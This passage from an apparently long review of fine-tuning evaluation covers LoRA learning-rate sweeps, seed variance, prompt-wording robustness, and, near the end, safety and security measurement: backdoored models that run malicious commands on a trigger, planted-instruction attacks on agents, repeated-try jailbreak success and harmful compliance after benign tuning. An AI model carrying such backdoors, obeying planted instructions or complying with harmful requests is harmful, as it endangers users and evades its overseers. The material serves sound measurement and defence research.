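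The starting values of A and B affect this curvature because LoRA's correction is their product. A change in either matrix has a larger effect on the output when the other is large. Plain LoRA starts with B at zero, so changing A has no effect at first. PiSSA gives both matrices large starting values, so a step of the same size changes the output more.

Lee and colleagues estimated the largest curvature at the start of training for one type of weight matrix in each layer of Qwen3-0.6B. The next table compares these estimates with the best learning rates they found, both relative to plain LoRA.

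| Method | Curvature relative to LoRA | Best rate lower than LoRA's by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Init[AB] | about 2 | 1.8 |
| MiLoRA | about 2 | 3.2 |
| PiSSA | about 10 | 10 |
| OLoRA and LoRA-GA | up to 100 | 18 |

The curvature puts the methods in the right order, and the match is very close for PiSSA. For OLoRA and LoRA-GA, it overstates the change in rate by up to a factor of five. Init[AB] and MiLoRA differ by only one step in the sweep, so that difference may mean little.

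Part of the mismatch could come from the optimiser. The formula describes plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW, which changes the effective curvature by rescaling. The curvature also changes during training. DoRA starts from the same point as LoRA, so a measurement at the start cannot explain why a method like it might need a different rate. The estimate takes about ten minutes per layer on one graphics processor, so it is still useful for deciding where to begin a sweep.

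### An 11-point lead at a very low rate

*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* shows how much a variant's apparent gain over plain LoRA can depend on the learning rate. Its main language experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA and 20 variants at eight learning rates. At the lowest rate, 0.000001, LoRA-GA scored 64.06% on GSM8K and plain LoRA 52.82%, a lead of more than 11 points. At 0.0001, the best variant, LoRA+, scored 75.59% and plain LoRA 75.51%, a difference of one problem out of the 1,319 in the test set.

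At the lowest learning rate, plain LoRA scored 22.7 points below its own best. LoRA-GA's 11-point lead at that rate therefore comes from comparing two undertrained models, of which LoRA-GA had learned faster. Its first gradients are about 100 times as large as plain LoRA's, which partly makes up for a learning rate that is too low. Raising plain LoRA's learning rate has the same effect.

On the HumanEval programming problems, only two variants beat LoRA at their best learning rates, both by small margins. The study ran every method with the same single seed, so differences of about a point are not enough to rank them. Chance is much less likely to explain why an 11-point lead shrank to almost nothing.

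### Settings that reverse a comparison of datasets

Researchers often judge an instruction dataset by training a model on it, but their training settings can favour one dataset over another. *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* (Moon, Seo and Lim, 2025) compared LIMA, a hand-curated set of 1,000 examples, with Alpaca-Longest, the 1,000 longest examples in the Alpaca dataset. An earlier study had found that Alpaca-Longest produced better models than LIMA.

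Moon and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B separately on two datasets, LIMA and Alpaca-Longest, under 16 settings. The settings combined two values each for the learning rate, its schedule (how it changes during training), the batch size and the number of epochs. They had GPT-4o judge which model gave better answers. They name five settings under which a researcher could report that Alpaca-Longest is better, and two under which LIMA looks better.

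The two settings that favoured LIMA were poor choices for both datasets. Moon and colleagues also compared each setting with a reference setting on 180 prompts. Under the two settings that favoured LIMA, the LIMA models lost to their reference version by 121 to 51 and 109 to 61, and the Alpaca-Longest models lost to theirs by 136 to 35 and 145 to 30, with the rest tied. LIMA probably did better than Alpaca-Longest under these settings because they harmed the Alpaca-Longest models more.

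Moon and colleagues consider Alpaca-Longest arguably better at the best settings they found, which agrees with the earlier study. Their claim in the abstract that arbitrary settings "can make any arbitrary conclusion" is too strong, at least for this pair of datasets. Their advice to compare datasets at the best settings found for each is sound.

Those best settings used 15 epochs, while seven of the ten earlier studies listed as fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples used three. Several of those studies chose a batch size of 128, which gives only 23 updates in three epochs, so their models may have been undertrained.

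Even with 16 settings, the best one is hard to identify. One of the two top settings beat the reference only 89 to 83 with LIMA and 100 to 73 with Alpaca-Longest. With 180 prompts, chance can produce a gap of about 26 wins. Settings that worked well for one model also did not work well for another. For Alpaca-Longest, one setting beat the reference 129 to 45 with Mistral-7B but lost 75 to 96 with Llama-2-7B.

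### Random seeds

In LoRA training, the seed normally sets the starting values of A and the order of the training examples, but software does not always apply it to both. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, reports that its seed did not control data shuffling. All three runs used the same example order, so the paper calls its reported spread a lower bound.

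Leaving out one source of randomness may matter less than one would expect. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained small language models from scratch, five for each kind of randomness. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, the last figure would be about 0.0105. Either source alone seems to be enough to change the course of training. Fine-tuning starts from trained weights, so the relative effects of the two sources could be different there.

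Results vary far more between seeds on some tasks than on others. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues with RoBERTa-large, the standard deviation over five seeds was 0.07 points on QQP, a large set of question pairs, and 18.2 points on one version of RTE, where the mean was 69.6%. Three runs at 84.5% and two at 47.3% would give this mean and standard deviation, so two runs probably failed to learn the task.

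Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used LoRA to train a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in the seed scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. In the lowest-scoring run, 41% of the answers lacked the requested final line, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had already drawn conclusions about training data and procedures from differences between single runs. Those differences were all smaller than the 7.7-point range between seeds, and they withdrew five of the conclusions.

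A seed can lower accuracy while leaving other measurements stable. In the same three runs, the models always reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning varied only from 132 to 152 words.

When some runs fail outright, a mean and standard deviation describe the results poorly, so a paper should also report how many runs failed and how the others scored. Failures may not appear at all if only a few seeds are tested. If each run has a one-in-three chance of failing, three runs will all succeed about 30% of the time.

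The learning rate affects how often runs collapse. In the Gemma experiments by Lee and colleagues, DoRA with a batch size of 128 did best at a learning rate of 0.0011, where it averaged 20.3% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. At the next higher rate, 0.002, it averaged 12.9% with a standard deviation of 10.0 points, which suggests that one of the three runs collapsed. The next lower rate lowered the average by only 0.7 points. A rate slightly below the best can therefore be safer for someone who will train only once.

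Choosing the best seed also creates a false advantage. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that the best of many BERT runs scored substantially higher than the expected score of a single run, especially on small datasets. If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of three runs is on average 0.85σ above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54σ above. A paper that compares its best run in ten with one run of the baseline therefore gives the new method an average advantage of 1.54σ from selection alone.

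### How many runs a one-point claim needs

More runs make the average score more precise. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a standard formula for the number of runs n that each method needs:

n ≥ 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ]²

Here Δ is the true difference between the methods, and σ is the standard deviation between seeds. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no difference, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting a difference of size Δ. The required number of runs grows with the square of σ/Δ, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. For a difference of one point, the formula gives these numbers of runs.

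| Standard deviation between seeds | Runs per method |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 1 | 21 |
| 2 | 84 |
| 4.4 | 407 |

The first row is typical of Lee and colleagues' results on Qwen3-0.6B near the best learning rates, and the last is the estimate for the Greek model. Two runs are too few in practice, because the formula treats σ as known and researchers have to estimate it. Three runs might be enough for a one-point claim in the first case, but the same claim in the last case would take more runs than any normal budget allows.

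Three runs also give a poor estimate of σ. For the Greek model, the 95% interval for σ is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so a one-point claim could need anywhere from about 110 to more than 16,000 runs. Researchers can save effort by estimating σ on a baseline before they test any new method. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons over several seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive. Researchers without the budget for such comparisons can limit their claims to larger differences.

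Repeated training does not remove the uncertainty from a limited test set. At 75% accuracy on 1,319 problems, the margin of error for a single model is about 2.3 percentage points. It is usually smaller for the difference between two models tested on the same problems, because both tend to fail on the hard ones.

### Whether it helps that a method works untuned

A defender of the newer methods could reply that few people run large sweeps. Thirteen learning rates with three seeds each require 39 training runs, and someone with a budget for one run may care little about what a method could achieve after tuning. On this view, LoRA-GA's lead at a very low learning rate is a real benefit. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* adds some support, reporting that when the batch size rose to 256 at a fixed learning rate, plain LoRA fell from 72.7% to 65.3% on GSM8K, while LoRA-GA largely kept its accuracy.

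Tolerance of bad settings is valuable, but a lead at one learning rate does not demonstrate it. Even untuned runs have to use some learning rate, and that choice can decide which method wins. On Qwen3-0.6B, PiSSA beats LoRA at a rate of 0.00002 but loses to it at 0.0002. PiSSA works well over a lower and narrower range of rates than LoRA, so its advantage at low rates does not show greater tolerance. Tolerance of one setting also does not imply tolerance of another. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the input to LoRA's matrices during training, cut LoRA-GA's score from 72.0% to 51.3% but barely affected most other methods.

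A fairer test chooses the settings on one model or task and then uses them unchanged on another. A small version of this test is possible with the scores published by Lee and colleagues. The next table shows the results of using each method's best learning rate for mathematics on Qwen3-0.6B for the same task on Gemma-3-1B, with the same rank and batch size.

| Method | Rate from Qwen | Gemma score at that rate | Best Gemma score | Loss |
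|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.0002 | 17.5 | 20.5 | 2.9 |
| DoRA | 0.00011 | 15.7 | 20.8 | 5.1 |
| Init[AB] | 0.00011 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 5.1 |
| MiLoRA | 0.000063 | 15.5 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| PiSSA | 0.00002 | 13.7 | 20.7 | 7.0 |

Every method loses several points. Plain LoRA loses the least, but its lead depends on a close choice between learning rates on Qwen. There, LoRA did only 0.14 points worse with a rate of 0.00011 than with 0.0002, and using 0.00011 on Gemma would have lost it 4.8 points. One transfer between two small models cannot establish which method has the best default, but it does not support the idea that these variants work better untuned.

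Tuning can also take far fewer runs than a full sweep. In the same scores, trying just three rates (0.000063, 0.0002 and 0.00063) brings all five methods within one point of their best on both models. These rates were chosen with hindsight, and other models may need different ones. Still, three runs per method would have avoided the 5-to-20-point errors that a single badly chosen rate can cause.

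## Instruction-following robustness: the same task worded differently

Researchers measure instruction-following robustness by giving the same model the same test questions in several wordings or formats and comparing the scores. Each wording should be one a competent user might write, unlike the garbled instructions in the earlier training experiments. Researchers should use security tests instead for instructions that an attacker plants in the input.

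### Stability and compliance

"Instruction following" can also mean doing what a prompt explicitly demands, such as keeping to a word limit. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a widely used benchmark for this. It has about 500 prompts with 25 types of demand that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning a keyword at least three times.

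IFEval produces four scores. The instruction-level score is the share of all instructions that the model follows, while the prompt-level score is the share of prompts in which it follows every instruction. If a prompt asks for 400 words and no commas, and the response gets only the length right, it earns credit for one of two instructions at the instruction level and no credit at the prompt level. Both scores have a strict version and a loose one, which forgives extras such as an introductory line.

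*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports the average of IFEval's four scores. In its experiments, training on a selected subset of the data improved results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but training on the full dataset gave better results on IFEval. IFEval can therefore show effects of fine-tuning that a paper's other benchmarks miss, but a better IFEval score is still little evidence of robustness to rewording.

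A model can respond consistently to different wordings of an instruction without following it. For example, a model that always writes 300 words will fail an instruction to write at least 400, however the user phrases it. IFEval uses only one wording of each prompt, so a model that passes might still fail when the prompt is reworded.

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) expands each of the 541 IFEval prompts into a group of ten related prompts. Its measure, reliable@10, is the share of groups in which a model passes all ten. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 95.9% on IFEval but about 78% on reliable@10, a relative drop of 18.3%. The relative drop for the small Qwen3-0.6B was 61.8%. Gemma-3-27B rose from 17th among the models on IFEval to 7th on reliable@10.

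Some of the drop occurs because a model must pass all ten prompts in a group. If GPT-5 passed 95.9% of prompts in every position and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten in 0.959¹⁰, or 66%, of the groups. Its actual result is better than that, so the drop does not show that the added prompts were harder on average. Besides rewordings, the groups include prompts that add a demand or change the original one, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". In a pilot experiment with Qwen3-8B, many responses failed even after a small change that made the limit more lenient, from "at most 600" words to "at most 610".

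### Measures over a set of wordings

Here is an invented example with the percentage accuracy of two models on five wordings of one task.

| Wording | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 77 |
| 2 | 80 | 81 |
| 3 | 84 | 74 |
| 4 | 86 | 80 |
| 5 | 88 | 78 |
| Mean | 80 | 78 |
| Worst case | 62 | 74 |
| Best case | 88 | 81 |
| Spread (best minus worst) | 26 | 7 |

B leads by 15 points on wording 1 and A leads by 10 on wording 5, so a paper that tested only one wording could favour either model. The better choice depends on who controls the wording. A company that uses one fixed prompt and has labelled examples to test it on can pick wording 5 and get 88% from model A. The operator of a public chatbot cannot choose how people phrase their requests. If all five wordings are equally common, A still gives more right answers overall, but people who tend to write like wording 1 get right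 answers only 62% of the time. For someone who must write a single prompt without testing it, B is safer because its worst case is 12 points higher and its mean is only 2 points lower.

The spread and the worst case both depend on how many wordings researchers test. The standard deviation, which is 9.4 points for A and 2.4 for B, depends less on that number.

All these measures start from the score for each wording, which can hide changes in individual answers. Suppose two wordings each give 80 right answers to 100 questions, but the errors fall on different questions. The spread is zero, yet the wording decides whether the model is right on 40 questions. Measures of agreement detect these changes. Perfect agreement is the share of questions on which the model is right in every wording or wrong in every wording. The variation ratio is the share of answers to one question that differ from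 the most common answer, so seven "yes" and three "no" give 0.3. *POSIX* (2024), which proposes its own index, treats sensitivity as separate from accuracy and notes that announcements of widely used models often omit sensitivity.

Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis, compares the two levels directly. If s(q, w) is the score on question q with wording w, then

overall spread = max over w of [mean over q of s(q, w)] − min over w of [mean over q of s(q, w)]

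per-question spread = mean over q of [max over w of s(q, w) − min over w of s(q, w)]

The overall spread cannot exceed the per-question spread. In the example with 100 questions, the overall spread is 0 points and the per-question spread is 40. Sadrieh calculates 1 − (overall spread/per-question spread), which is the share of the variation that no fixed ranking of the wordings can explain. This share averaged 54% over four models and 11 datasets. On most datasets there was no single bad wording to avoid, because a wording that hurt on one question helped on another.

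A model that guessed anew for each wording would score close to 100% on this percentage, because its answers would vary between wordings while its average stayed the same. The highest values in the thesis, 88% to 93%, come from Qwen3-0.6B on WiC, a test of word meanings, and on ANLI, a hard test of whether one text follows from another. Guessing may explain much of the variation in these results.

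### Changes of format only

In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) changed the punctuation, capitalization, spacing and answer-option labels in prompts, but not the wording. They compared four methods of reducing sensitivity to these changes on eight models with up to 9 billion parameters and 52 tasks, all classification or multiple choice. The baseline was a prompt with two worked examples, and the main measure was the spread of results across ten formats.

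The most successful method, Batch Calibration, needs no training. It corrects the model's tendency to favour one answer in a given format:

adjusted score of answer y = log p(y | x) − average of log p(y | x′) over a batch of inputs x′

Batch Calibration subtracts each answer's average score across a batch of inputs, which corrects for a format that makes the model lean towards "yes" on every input. It reduced the spread significantly on six of the eight models and raised average accuracy on all of them. Averaging the predicted probabilities over several formats reduced the spread on four models but lowered accuracy.

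LoRA training on examples in varied formats mostly helped models learn the task and did little to make them less sensitive to format. It raised accuracy far more than the methods that leave the weights unchanged. But it reduced the spread across formats on only one of the eight models, increased it on another and made no significant difference on the other six.

Both leading methods performed worse under some changes in the data. Seleznyov and colleagues resampled each task so that 90% of the examples had the same right answer. Batch Calibration then penalised that answer for being common, and its average rank among the five approaches worsened from 2.6 to 3.2, behind the baseline at 2.7. LoRA stayed first, at 1.7. When the researchers trained LoRA on an outside dataset instead, its accuracy fell below the baseline. New combinations of familiar format elements had little effect on LoRA's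 robustness, which was already low.

Two much larger models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, had smaller average spreads on a subset of ten tasks, at 3.2 and 4.5 points, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Their spreads still reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks. A majority vote over several formats cut their average spreads to 1.8 and 2.8 points. Newer models have replaced all four, so these figures are a poor guide to current models, but the vote needs no access to a model's internals and is easy to try on any of them.

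### Training on several wordings

An early study suggested that tuned models do worse with unfamiliar instructions. Ni, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models*, gave six models the same sentences under two kinds of instruction, each in four phrasings. One was a multiple-choice question, a format used in the models' training. The other was an unfamiliar instruction to classify the relationship between two names in the sentence. Average F1 was lower with the unfamiliar kind in 18 of 24 comparisons, and the standard deviation between phrasings was higher in 15. For the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 on one dataset, F1 fell from 66.8 to 49.8 and the standard deviation rose from 1.3 to 3.8. The multiple-choice format may also be easier in itself, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole difference.

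Training on more wordings should help if unfamiliar wording is the problem. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* tested this with four models, 48 training datasets and 11 test datasets whose task types did not appear in training. Each test dataset had 5 to 15 human-written wordings, which differ in vocabulary, framing and the order of the options.

The simplest strategy used one wording per dataset. Three others used all the wordings and differed only in how they filled each training batch. Two more added a second training objective. PPCL penalises differences between the model's output probabilities for two wordings of the same example. CoIN moves the model's internal representations of the two wordings closer together and moves representations of different examples further apart. The table gives each strategy's score with the worst wording of each test dataset, averaged over the 11 datasets.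 Scores are ROUGE-L multiplied by 100, where ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words shared with the reference answer.

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording per dataset | 30.8 | 21.0 | 41.6 | 51.9 |
| All wordings, shuffled | 40.6 | 31.0 | 48.5 | 45.8 |
| One wording per batch | 44.9 | 36.3 | 46.2 | 49.3 |
| All wordings of an example in one batch | 45.2 | 37.9 | 46.7 | 46.4 |
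| PPCL | 36.8 | 31.6 | 48.0 | 47.0 |
| CoIN | 39.2 | 30.2 | 48.0 | 53.0 |

Every strategy with several wordings raised the worst-case score on the first three models. On Llama-3.1-8B, all except CoIN lowered it, by 2.6 to 6.1 points. The two large models were trained with LoRA and the two small ones with full fine-tuning, so the smaller benefit on large models could come from either their size or the training method.

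Training on several wordings also means more training updates. When the two small models were trained on one wording for five epochs to match the number of updates, their worst-case scores rose to 35.4 and 24.2. Extra training can therefore account for about a third of the gain from using one wording per batch on Qwen3-0.6B and about a fifth on Llama-3.2-1B. The rest presumably comes from the variety of wordings.

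*Prompt-Robust Language Models* recommends one wording per batch or plain shuffling. Putting all wordings of an example in one batch did slightly better in the worst case on both small models, but worse in the best case. The paper attributes the weakness of this strategy to conflicting updates, because at least two wordings push the weight in opposite directions on 57% to 64% of the parameters. Five unrelated updates would conflict on 94% of the parameters by chance, so the wordings agree more than the paper's percentages suggest.

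Consistency across wordings can fail to transfer from training tasks to unseen ones. When Llama-3.2-1B was trained with PPCL, its output probabilities differed less between wordings than with any other strategy on the training tasks, but more than with any other on the unseen tasks. Measuring consistency only on the training tasks would have made PPCL look successful.

A large gap remained even with the training strategy that narrowed it most. Averaged over the four models, the difference between best and worst wording was 40% of the mean score with that strategy, compared with 56% after training on one wording. Putting worked examples in the prompt is an alternative to tuning. With four examples and no training, Qwen3-8B scored 46.9 in the worst case, about as much as it did after training with one wording per batch. The examples came from the test datasets themselves, which gave this approach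 an advantage.

Sadrieh, also first author of *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, makes a different recommendation in the thesis. Shuffling all wordings had the highest average score of the batch-filling methods on three of the four models. Sadrieh trained mainly on wordings that share the same expected answer, which may explain some of the disagreement. Sadrieh also found that the choice of a single training wording could change the average by 8.4 points on Qwen3-8B, so the baseline in such comparisons is also sensitive to wording.

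The thesis proposes another remedy. It computes a separate update for each wording, finds the dominant direction for each weight and averages only the updates that agree with that direction. This roughly halved the variation between wordings on individual questions for the two small models, but did little to improve results on the worst wording overall. The advantage disappeared on the two models trained with LoRA. Sadrieh counted only questions that a model could solve in at least one wording, to avoid rewarding consistent failure. In one of the examples that Sadrieh inspected by hand, the new method made the model give the same wrong answer to every wording.

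### How the scoring method changes the verdict

Researchers can compare the text a model writes with a reference answer, or they can use ranking, which checks which of several given answers the model assigns the highest probability. Ranking cannot detect answers in the wrong format, which a reworded instruction may well cause. Sadrieh argues that a model can therefore look robust under ranking while its freely written answers vary a great deal.

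The next table, based on scores in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, gives the gap in points between the best and worst wording for the models trained on one wording per dataset.

| Model | Free answers | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.9 | 14.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 31.0 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7 | 7.3 |

Llama-3.1-8B is the most stable of the four models when they write their answers and the least stable under ranking. PPCL raised this model's worst-case score from 45.8 to 48.7 under ranking but lowered it from 51.9 to 47.0 when the model wrote its answers.

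Qwen3-8B averaged about 50% accuracy under ranking, and guessing would give about 42% on these 11 datasets, so the model had little accuracy to lose with a bad wording. Sadrieh attributes its small differences under ranking to a ceiling effect, but its accuracy was closer to chance than to the ceiling. A small gap under ranking can therefore reflect poor performance as well as a lenient test.

Seleznyov and colleagues also found more variation in written answers than under ranking, on all eight of their models. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across formats was about 16 points for written answers and 1.5 under ranking. The researchers counted a written answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly after some tidying.

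Yet ranking can exaggerate sensitivity too. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B under ranking ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When it wrote its answers and another language model judged whether they meant the same as the reference, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the range in this case as 17 points, but 12 scores with that range must have a standard deviation of at least 3.5, so 1.7 is probably what it should say.)

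The same model was stable under ranking in one study and unstable in the other. A likely reason is that the expected answers matched the model's usual way of replying better in one study than in the other. Some of the templates used by Hua and colleagues replaced option letters with numbers, and if a model would normally begin its reply differently, its probabilities for the listed options may be misleading. Exact-match scoring of written answers can cause the same problem. A judge that scores answers by meaning avoids it, as does a good scoring program. On a mathematics benchmark where the program recognised equivalent expressions, the order of the models was about as stable as with the judge.

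Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how answers are scored rather than from the models. A wrongly formatted answer can still be a real failure, depending on how it is used. A person can understand "the second option" in place of "B", but software designed to read a single letter may be unable to process it.

Even with better scoring, individual answers vary more across templates than the stable averages suggest. Human annotators checked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark in all 12 templates. The model was either right in every template or wrong in every template on 73% of questions overall and 52% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. On the rest, whether it was right depended on the template. Hua and colleagues treat these figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact, which fits the average scores much better than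 the individual answers.

### Stable scores for changing summaries

When the output is a longer text, a score can stay almost constant while the text changes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, tuned three summarisation models with LoRA and altered the articles to be summarised. They call this prompt robustness, although the instruction stayed the same, so their experiment is closer to the tests of altered inputs. They used three measures:

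- The performance drop rate is the relative drop in ROUGE-L.
- The edit rate is the share of words that must change to turn the summary of the clean article into that of the altered one.
- Self-BERTScore compares the meaning of the two summaries using a language model's representations of their words. Li and colleagues report 1 minus this score, so a higher value means a larger change.

The table shows results for BART-base, a small model, on news articles. SMART is an existing robust training method, and S²R² is the method Li and colleagues propose.

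| Method | Alteration | Change in ROUGE-L | Edit rate | 1 − Self-BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | Typing errors and deletions | 0.1% | 14% | 0.06 |
| SMART | Paraphrase | 1.8% | 88% | 0.42 |
| S²R² | Typing errors and deletions | 0.1% | 17% | 0.07 |
| S²R² | Paraphrase | 0.6% | 89% | 0.45 |

Paraphrasing the article changed almost 90% of the summary but barely changed the ROUGE-L score. The new summary may be just as good, because an article has many acceptable summaries. But it may also contain a wrong name or number, which would have little effect on word overlap with the reference.

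Li and colleagues designed S²R² with such errors in mind. During training, it divides each output into segments and gives extra weight to those whose meaning shifts most. But all three measures compare whole summaries, so the results do not show whether S²R² prevents errors in particular facts. On these articles, S²R²'s summaries changed slightly more on average than SMART's, by both edit rate and Self-BERTScore.

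Its advantage in ROUGE-L is also smaller than reported. Li and colleagues report an average change 81% smaller than SMART's, but their average seems to let rises and falls cancel out. Averaging the sizes of the three listed changes, regardless of direction, gives a 60% reduction, from 0.65% to 0.26% of the score, a difference too small to matter to a reader. Comparing the names, numbers and conclusions in each pair of summaries would better test whether an altered article had misled the model.

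## Safety and security tests after fine-tuning

A good average over random changes to the input is weak evidence of security, because an attacker searches for the inputs that make a model fail. A model that refuses a harmful request in 999 of 1,000 wordings has an excellent average, but an attacker can still succeed by finding the one wording it doesn't refuse.

An attacker can also succeed through persistence. If a request has a chance p of working each time, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of K tries works is

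1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p at 1%, this comes to about 40% for 50 tries and 98% for 392. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show how much the number of tries affects published results. Huang and colleagues, for example, had reported success rates of 89% for their own attack and 31% for a rival, but they sampled 392 answers per request for their own and one for the rival. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, and 83% of the requests got at least one answer judged harmful. Chu and colleagues had found 31% with one answer per request, though with a different judge (the person or program that decides whether an answer is harmful).

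### Four denominators for "attack success rate"

Researchers use the name "attack success rate" for several measures that divide by different things.

| Test | Successes | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | Harmful requests that the model answers | All harmful requests in the test |
| Backdoor in a classifier | Inputs that the trigger flips to the attacker's label | Inputs that the model otherwise labels correctly, with a label other than the attacker's |
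| Planted instructions | Runs in which the model obeys the planted instruction | All runs with a planted instruction |
| Leakage of training data | Planted secrets that the model reveals | All planted secrets tested |

Accuracy under attack, the measure used earlier for text classifiers, divides by all test items.

The harmful-compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates it as 1 minus the refusal rate and detects refusals by phrases such as "I'm sorry". A garbled answer without such a phrase therefore counts as compliance.

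A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label every review containing the trigger as negative. Of 200 test reviews, 100 are positive, and the model labels 90 of those correctly without the trigger. If adding the trigger flips 81 of those 90 to negative, the backdoor success rate is 81/90, or 90%. Dividing by all 200 reviews would give 40.5%.

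Researchers should report clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on inputs without the trigger, next to this rate, because a backdoor that ruined ordinary performance would be easy to notice. They should also report how often the harmful behaviour appears without the trigger. Li and colleagues tuned five models to carry out computer commands and gave each a backdoor. All five performed the malicious action on every input with the trigger and on 5% to 100% of the inputs without it. Yet all five followed the user's instructions correctly on every clean input, so an ordinary test of the task would have missed the problem.

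Planted instructions are commands hidden in material that a model reads while working, such as a file or web page. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, tested general models without further tuning. On average, a language model acting as judge found 19.6% of attacked runs compromised, and a rule-based check found 15.4%. For GPT-5, the judge found 26.3% of attacked runs compromised, but the model completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so at least 20.6% were both judged compromised and completed.

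Researchers can calculate the success rate for one kind of attack per attempt or per goal. If an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 100 goals and succeeds once on each of 50 goals, the success rate is 5% per attempt and 50% per goal.

### A worked example

Suppose a company tunes a model to sort customer complaints, and its accuracy rises from 80% to 92%. The company also tests the model on 100 harmful requests, and it answers 2 before tuning and 20 after. The harmful-compliance rate has risen by 18 percentage points, or tenfold, but the refusal rate has fallen from 98% to 80%, a relative drop of only about 18%. The same change can therefore look alarming or modest depending on the measure. The complaint test can't detect the change because it contains no harmful requests.

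With 100 requests, the 95% interval is about 1% to 7% before tuning and 13% to 29% after, so the choice of requests is unlikely to explain the increase. Training with a different seed could still give a different figure.

The 20% also applies to a single try. If every request has a 20% chance of working each time, ten tries will succeed on 89% of requests. If the model always answers the same 20% of requests and always refuses the rest, ten tries will still succeed on only 20%. The company can repeat each request to find out which case is closer to the truth.

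Errors by the judge distort the result as well. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measurement as

measured rate = true rate × a + (1 − true rate) × b

Here a is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and b is the share of safe answers that it flags by mistake. If a is 90% and b is 5%, true harmful-answer rates of 2% and 20% are measured as 6.7% and 22%, so a tenfold increase looks about threefold. Tuning can also change b. If the tuned model's style led the judge to flag 25% of safe answers, a true rate that stayed at 2% would be measured as 26.3%, wrongly suggesting that tuning had made the model dangerous.

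### Loss of safety after harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make a model answer more harmful requests even when the training data contain nothing harmful. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, studied how reliably researchers can measure this effect. They tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. They used 14,624 examples from each dataset, none of them questions about safety. They trained with LoRA for five epochs, used five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and saved the model after every epoch. They tested the models on 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark that covers 44 categories of risk. Another language model judged whether each answer fulfilled the request.

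Harmful compliance rose substantially in all four combinations of model and dataset, but the size of the rise varied across seeds. In the most extreme case, Llama after four epochs on Dolly, the rate ranged from 73% to 82%, a difference of about 40 requests. A comparison of two safety methods with one run each could show a nine-point gap even if the methods were equally safe.

Repeated tests of the same tuned model also gave different results, because the model's word choice was partly random. Results generally varied more than they did before tuning. In one example, a tuned model refused a request for abuse aimed at foreign students in one test and complied in another.

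To find out what caused the loss of safety, Fraser and colleagues replaced the answers in both datasets with answers written by Llama. Harmful compliance rose much less after training on these answers, and with the Dolly questions, safety improved after the first epoch. They conclude that the loss of safety comes mainly from new content in the data rather than from the mechanics of training.

The paper calls both starting models instruction-tuned, but it links to the versions without instruction tuning. If the experiments used those versions, part of the rise may instead come from the models learning to answer requests, which they would not learn from their own earlier answers.

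Compliance rates also don't measure how harmful the responses are. When asked for political insults, one tuned Llama model produced a mild remark about the economy, which the judge still counted as compliance. Fraser and colleagues tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's interface, and it complied less often afterward. They suspect OpenAI adds its own safeguards, so this result can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

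### Why studies of harmless data disagree

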